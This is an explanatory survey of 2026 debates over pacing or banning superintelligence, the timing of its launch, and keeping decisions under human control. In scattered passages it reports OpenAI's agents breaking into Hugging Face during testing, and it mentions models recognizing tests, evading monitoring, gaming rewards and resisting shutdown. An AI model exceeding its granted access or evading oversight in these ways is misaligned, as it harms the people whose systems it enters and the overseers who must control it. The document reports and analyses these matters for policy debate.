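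Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. It is about 1.39 for the weaker model in this example and 0.92 for the better one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

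Nobody at OpenAI knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki expects more transformative ones between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so he wants a measure that works even if nobody has thought of the right test. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

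Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The clearest is that it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, companies train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded when it succeeds. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

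Kaplan illustrated the point with four OpenAI models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

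If developers had agreed not to go below a score of 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which was more capable. The score also tracks capability poorly over time. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal.

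Kaplan also warns that companies could game the number once it became a target. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing the task properly. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. They could then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

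Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. His figures are a strong argument against limiting perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already listed the same weakness and proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan's tests of finished models can find only the abilities that someone thought to test, which is the drawback Pachocki wanted to avoid. A limit that used both perplexity and tests of finished models would miss less.

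### If-then commitments

Both companies' plans rely on if-then commitments. A developer promises in advance to apply a particular safeguard, or stop until it can, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will emerge can still agree on how to respond, and the promise requires little of the developer if the ability never emerges.

When a newly trained model advances the frontier, one of Anthropic's current safety rules bars the company's researchers from using it for 14 days in work meant to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows recursive self-improvement and gives people time to study the new model. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

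The length of the wait matters. If a company finished a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for about 15% of the time. With a 90-day wait, researchers would get each model just as its successor was finished, so AI research would run about one model behind.

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. AI companies justify releasing models partly by showing that they lack dangerous abilities, but the companies are running out of tests hard enough to show this, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. A model that passes every test might be slightly better than the tests require, or far better. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. A cautious company could apply the safeguard whenever it cannot rule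 the ability out, but the safeguard would sometimes be unnecessary.

Outsiders also need to know whether the company did what it promised. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The company did mention a delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that some delay took place. Embedded evaluators could check such claims for outsiders if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

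### Objections and replies

Supporters of a ban think a slower race still ends in disaster. Casar, who co-sponsored the American bill, answered Amodei's November essay by repeating that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If methods that work on today's models fail on a superintelligence, an extra year or two of studying today's models might not help.

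Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

But pacing could also end in a permanent stop. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers who could never demonstrate sufficient safeguards could never pass the limit. Pacing differs from a conditional ban in its default. It lets development continue until a measurement triggers a stop, so a dangerous ability that nobody measured could get through. A conditional ban keeps development stopped until someone shows that it is safe to continue, so the same gap in measurement would lead to lost time and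 benefits instead.

Other critics distrust the people proposing the slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but does not think the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to government control as well. He argues that firms with large legal teams would write the rules to keep competitors out, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check.

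Amodei's proposed law partly addresses this. It would let a government agency or an authorized third party block a model, and a company that complied could still face lawsuits over harm it caused. Slowing down can also put a leading company at a real competitive disadvantage, as OpenAI reported when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Who drafts the rules matters too, because a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to satisfy rules that its established rivals had helped to write.

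A badly designed slowdown could also make AI more dangerous. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the July statement but warned that pacing works only if it is international and done well. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning, for example, is that a rule meant to make AI safer could push developers toward riskier training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out a different problem, that delaying only public releases would not slow the growth of capabilities because companies could keep building stronger models in private.

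Supporters of pacing reply that these are reasons to work on the tools now, while there is time to find their flaws. Even Sawyer, who suspects pacing would do more harm than good, signed the statement because he would rather have a planned slowdown than a panicked response to a crisis.

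## The case against holding superintelligence back

Some opponents of restrictions agree that superintelligence might kill everyone, but argue that waiting for it kills people too. Others think superintelligence is the wrong thing to make policy about, because the effects of AI depend mostly on how people and institutions use it.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could cure those conditions, each year of delay would mean many deaths it could have prevented. Supporters of a ban count a 10% chance of extinction as 800 million expected deaths, which is about as many people as now die every 13 years.

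Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, models this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, he argues that everyone now alive will die if nobody does. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

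His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

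(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − x must exceed about 0.03, so launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%.

The general version of the rule also takes account of how good life is. Launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly chance after a successful launch. Quality of life is q0 without superintelligence and q1 after success. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m years, so a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − x) × q1/m1 with one. The formula gives the risk x at which the two are equal.

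The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60 and left the quality of life unchanged, m0 would be 1/40, m1 would be 1/60, and the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also became twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be two thirds.

### When to launch

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait. He assumes that researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year and that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate of safety progress.

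Suppose the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then sets the launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But during that year a fortieth of the population would die and lose an 81% chance of a very long life, a loss that also comes to about 2 points. Waiting any longer would lose more than it gained.

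The table gives the best waiting times for several cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 1%, with discounting | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10%, with discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
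| 50%, with or without discounting | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if researchers make fast progress on safety. If progress is very slow, waiting is nearly useless unless the danger is extreme. The longest waits make sense between these two cases, when the risk is high and researchers reduce it slowly.

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At Bostrom's rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

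Bostrom also considers people who value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. In one example, the discount rate is 3% and life after success is twice as good as before. Launching starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone, and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is then 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%. But the model can also support a long ban. Someone who puts the starting risk at 99%, close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and expects researchers to remove 1% of the remaining risk each year should wait 35 years, or 97 with discounting.

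### A short pause at the end

A pause might do more good at some times than at others. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use it to speed up their work, though progress slows as they run out of easy problems. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers with a finished system reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year for five years.

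In Bostrom's example, safety researchers would remove nearly half the risk in the first 16 months after the system exists. At 5% a year, the rate before it exists, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. The best pause in this example lasts about 16 months, whether the risk when the system is ready is 20% or 50%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, speeding up the approach to AGI is worthwhile because the period of faster safety work then starts sooner.

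The rates in Bostrom's model are assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of extinction. A late pause also requires people to keep control of the finished system while they study it, and supporters of a ban doubt that they can. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. The tests Bostrom adds to his model are weak, because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each one four times out of five.

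Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months, much less than the 16 months in his example. He also worries that a government pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and that a temporary pause could become permanent if leaders found a reason to wait every year. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

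### Wealth against years of life

Bostrom's case for launching rests mainly on longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones examines what happens if AI mostly makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk a government should accept if it wants to maximize total well-being.

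The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. When gamma is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's life today scores 6, no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7.

| Gamma | Acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
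|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion (gamma) of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. People who already live well have a lot to lose and little to gain from more goods. Poor people would gain more from growth, so they could reasonably accept more risk.

Longer life changes the result because people do not tire of it in the same way. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones explained that a person may die of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. He also called for far more spending on safety.

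Economic growth alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction. The case for hurrying holds only if superintelligence would extend lives, and would do so much sooner than medicine could without it.

### What the models leave out

Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they accept. One reason is that extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

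Giving future people even modest weight greatly changes Bostrom's results. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait reduced the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%, and those people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

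Bostrom told another critic in the same discussion that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct moral view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, which makes it worth studying separately. He also argued that governments give far more weight to current citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now. They do, but the reader's result does not require giving both groups equal weight. Bostrom's own earlier work, which counted future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

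Jones, however, found that if future generations would live longer too, a government that cares about them might accept a risk above 90% to halve the death rate. But in that model, people either take the risk now or never get the benefit. If they could build a safer system later, only the generations that lived during the delay would lose the extra years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that his analysis can inform the choice, regardless of who should make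 it. This reply defends the paper, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the paper's conclusions without asking anyone.

The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose one person in a hundred lived 1,400 more years and the other 99 still lived 40. The average would rise to 53.6 years, and the formula would allow a 25% risk of extinction. For those 99 people, any risk would be a pure loss. Bostrom considers differences in age, health and wealth. He argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait, but this argument works only if they would get the treatments.

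Several readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The exact figure matters less once he adds discounting. At 3% a year, even an infinite lifespan would raise the highest acceptable risk only from 44% to about 45%.

His assumption about current deaths matters more. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whatever their age. The true figure is under 0.8%, because most people die old. The model therefore overstates deaths during short delays by a factor of about three. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a realistic death rate would favor waiting several years instead of eight months.

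People might also live longer without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. His critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Many supporters of restrictions want to use narrower AI to look for one.

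These objections weaken the case for accepting a large risk, but delay could still let people die whom superintelligence would have saved. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 16 months. Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence for decades to avoid a risk that small has to give weight to future generations or doubt that superintelligence would save many lives.

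### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They think Bostrom and his critics are both wrong to imagine a moment when someone launches superintelligence.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. The later stages are often slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took around 40 years. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already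 prescribed antibiotics. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test AI carefully before they rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "superintelligence" conflates ability with power. A system might be brilliant at finance, but it can move a bank's money only if it has access to the accounts. They would have people control AI by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

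Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could cause damage everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the sender is advertising a product or stealing passwords, but an email provider can block suspicious messages whichever model wrote them.

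The case for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" does not require certainty that superintelligence will never arrive. Secure software, for instance, is useful either way. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic restrictions could do serious harm by concentrating power and weakening the defenses that depend on many people having access to AI.

The history of electricity is good evidence that hospitals and factories will adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. If AI-assisted research led to superintelligence, the most dangerous period could come before most organizations had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI research includes open-ended work, such as choosing which problems matter, that may limit how much of the research can be automated.

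The escape of OpenAI's agents complicates the distinction between ability and power. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by finding weaknesses, without anyone giving them access, which suggests that a system with enough ability can acquire power for itself. But the incident also supports the case for resilience, because better security might have stopped them. AI can also help improve security, as its work on Linux showed.

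A stronger objection from supporters of a ban is that nobody can recover from extinction. Resilience can reduce the risk by making it harder for an AI system to seize computers or build a biological weapon, but nobody knows whether such defenses would hold against a system far more capable than their designers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can calculate a reliable probability of such a disaster, and governments should not base drastic policies on guesses. Their skepticism applies equally to estimates that the risk is tiny. Some measures make sense on either view, including incident reporting and giving outside evaluators access to AI companies.

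### Free innovation by default

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the strong precautionary principle. For superintelligence, the burden of proof would fall on the government that wanted to restrict it, not on the company that wanted to build it.

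His main reason is that people learn by trying things. As the commercial internet grew in the 1990s, American officials mostly let companies offer new services without asking permission, and nobody could have predicted all that they would invent. A regulator who has to imagine every possible harm beforehand will block many useful products, and the public will never know what it lost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also criticizes strong precaution for overlooking lost benefits.

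Thierer would still hold companies responsible, but he would deal with most harms after they appear, through lawsuits, product recalls and laws against fraud. Judges and regulators would then have a real injury to examine instead of a prediction. He also opposes worldwide controls on AI, partly because enforcing them could require dangerous amounts of surveillance and government power. MIRI's researchers concede that the treaty they propose carries some of this risk.

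This approach suits a program that recommends antibiotics much better than it suits superintelligence. If the program gives bad advice, doctors can stop using it, patients can sue and the developer can correct it. But a court cannot compensate anyone after human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than the responsible company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to be careful.

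Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary when a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is over whether the danger is tangible and immediate enough to justify restrictions now. Supporters of a ban reply that if a system could resist correction, people might have no time left to act once the danger was immediate.

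## The case for keeping some decisions human however good AI becomes

Most of the dispute over superintelligence is about danger, so good evidence of safety would settle much of it. But such evidence wouldn't persuade a judge who thinks even a flawless machine shouldn't pass sentence. To defend that view, the judge needs an argument that holds even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than he does. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have offered several such arguments, which don't all apply to the same decisions.

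### Weizenbaum's objection

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Users thought the program was intelligent, which disturbed him. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct. But he argued that computers "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their answers on grounds that no person should accept (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

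*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduces the book's argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore the parts of experience that nobody can put into words. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy.

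Buchanan, who was then helping to build one of the first programs that recommended antibiotics, doubted both premises. Treating people as anonymous is sometimes right, as when officials count votes without knowing who cast them. And if the second premise were decisive, even the worst human decision maker would be preferable to the best possible program.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought it would learn from a different kind of life, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", saw no good objection to computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He accepted that surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient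 while they cut, but thought they should never lose sight of the whole person. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

Researchers could test that fear. If patients who talked to a good program thought no less of themselves afterward, this part of the argument would fail. The claim about alien intelligence is harder to test, and it has become less obvious now that AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A defender of Weizenbaum can reply that no model has grown old, feared prison or had to live under the laws it applies, while a judge shares all of that with the defendant. This explains why a defendant might want a human judge, but it doesn't show that he would be wrong to choose a machine.

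### Who answers for the harm

People normally hold an operator responsible for what a machine does because the operator knows how it works and can control it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. They keep changing after they leave the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. If such a machine causes harm, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

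Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signaled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could behave unexpectedly, and the commander who sent the aircraft out did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

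One objection is that societies can assign responsibility in advance. A dog's owner often has to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted, and a commander could agree to answer for whatever the aircraft did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, accept that this can work for compensation. But criminal guilt usually requires more, including knowledge, intention and a real chance to act differently. Convicting a commander who had none of these would be unfair, and prosecutors would struggle to do it.

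Sparrow's argument is weaker against a machine that does much less harm than people do. If autonomous aircraft killed half as many civilians as human pilots, banning them would ensure there was someone to blame, but more civilians would die. The argument also depends on nobody having enough control over the machine to be responsible for it, and engineers and armies might be able to change that.

### What meaningful human control requires

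The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Many governments endorsed the principle before anyone had said exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into something engineers could design for.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have a theory of responsibility in which people control what they do when their behavior responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this control, and a driver who has fallen asleep does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and proposed two conditions for control.

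- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** Someone can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

The hospital system that chooses antibiotics would fail the tracking condition if it kept prescribing the last-resort drug after doctors had decided to reserve that drug for resistant infections. It would fail the tracing condition if the doctors did not know when it was likely to be wrong and its developers had never considered how a hospital would use it.

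On this account, having a human in the loop is not enough, and it is not always necessary. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on approves attacks without controlling them. A ship's defense system, by contrast, might shoot down missiles without waiting for approval and still satisfy both conditions, provided that it held fire when an airliner appeared and that a captain who understood its weaknesses had decided to switch it on. Whether real operators understand their systems that well is an empirical question.

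A perfectly aligned superintelligence would meet one condition by responding to people's moral reasons, but it could still fail the tracing condition because nobody would understand what it was capable of. Altman and Brockman have a similar worry about aligned systems.

Even with tracking, engineers cannot settle whose reasons the system should follow when those reasons conflict. The hospital wants to save the last-resort drug for future patients, but the current patient wants it now. Someone has to choose between them before the system can track anything.

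### Dignity

Some people object to autonomous weapons even if a commander remains fully responsible. They hold that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine. The Holy See has taken this position.

Jaura (2026) explains in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* that an autonomous weapon selects a person by comparing sensor data with a target profile, which might include clothing, movements, phone signals and known associates. Jaura argues that this crosses a moral boundary even when the weapon works exactly as designed, because it reduces a person to data. The victim's family may never learn which data led to the attack. Jaura reports that Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls for strict limits on military AI, centered on human dignity and the sanctity of life. The International Committee of the Red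 Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing some that target objects such as radars and incoming missiles.

But an artillery crew that fires at a point on a map knows even less about the people it kills. Jaura concedes that a precise weapon might spare civilians, and that frightened, angry or prejudiced soldiers have committed atrocities with the simplest weapons. Civilians near the front line would probably prefer whichever weapon was less likely to kill them.

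Jaura replies that a soldier can hesitate. The soldier can notice a child, refuse an order, or decide against an attack that the law permits. Part of this argument depends on ability, and a future machine might recognize a child or a surrender more reliably than a soldier does. The rest is the view that killing should be an act that someone chose and could have refused. Anyone who holds this view must also object to anti-personnel mines, which likewise kill without anyone choosing the victim. Most countries have banned those mines, though largely because they go on killing civilians after a war ends.

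Criminal sentencing may need to stay human for a different reason. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's condemnation, which is why a prison sentence differs from a quarantine of the same length. If he was right, a sentence must come from someone who can condemn the offender. A machine can calculate that seven years is the usual term for a robbery, but it isn't a member of the community that the robber wronged.

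A critic could suggest that the machine choose the sentence and a judge pronounce it. That would preserve the condemnation only if the judge had considered the sentence and could have refused to pass it, so she would have to do much of the work herself. Insisting on this is supposed to protect defendants' dignity, but it can also harm them. If a tired judge gives ten years where a fairer machine would have given seven, the defendant spends three extra years in prison.

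### Power that people can question and remove

An AI system might also make good decisions without having the right to make them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to make public decisions. He based his argument on an older one against rule by experts, that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to rule them. He argued that power is legitimate only if citizens can take part in public decisions and understand how officials reach them. Algorithms might make such participation and understanding impossible even while producing better results.

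He considered keeping algorithms out of government and helping people keep up with them. He doubted that either would work without giving up other things people value, such as the better decisions algorithms can provide.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined whether individuals should have a right to have a human make decisions about them. He considered four possible justifications: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state treat them as individuals, and harms to the rest of society. He concluded that none of them justified a general right. Human officials are often inaccurate, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

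Huq's argument is persuasive for decisions such as housing benefit claims. A family that has lost its benefit needs a correct decision quickly and a way to challenge a wrong one, and a good machine with an effective appeals process might provide both. But somebody has to decide what counts as a well-calibrated machine, which errors matter most and when to replace it. If another AI system made those decisions and no person could overrule it, the family's right would depend on machines alone.

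People already accept some officials they cannot vote out, such as central bankers and senior judges. They can still elect a legislature that changes the central bank's mandate or how the country appoints judges. So the legitimacy argument requires that people keep the power to change the system that makes decisions, even if a human doesn't make each one.

### Many small handovers

That power can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a city lets AI plan its bus routes, then draft its budget, then write its building rules, and each change saves money and pleases residents. After twenty years the council can still vote against the AI's budget, but nobody at city hall knows how to write an alternative.

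*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces loyal, since they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

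If AI did most of this work, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to competitors that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival countries.

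Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

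Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from ordinary taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and run the oil industry, so it doesn't show what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because a society in serious trouble might stop building data centers. But that possibility would be a poor safeguard if the economy kept growing while people lost control of it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect in the milder version of their scenario, where people might even be richer than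 before.

The argument rests on a series of plausible mechanisms, since no society has yet been able to do without most of its people's work. Even so, it exposes a weakness in judging each delegation separately, because the city's residents could approve every step toward a result they would have rejected if offered it all at once. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the total, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They support laws that reserve critical decisions for people but expect them to be mostly a stopgap, because the more a delegation is worth, the harder companies will try to get around the law. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

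### The demand for human control

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He expected AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people could understand or monitor. He also found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He thought the whole industry would probably have to change course to avoid this.

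Wang did not explain how. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to his followers that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor called for the government to intervene. Wang added that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had asked AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

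*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is more specific. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, including Bengio, Bannon and Rice, who also signed the petition against superintelligence. It repeats the Asilomar principle on delegation and adds that people need both the authority and the capacity to understand AI systems and override them. Under the declaration, powerful systems must have an off-switch, and developers must not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also states that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future" and that companies must not use AI to escape legal responsibility.

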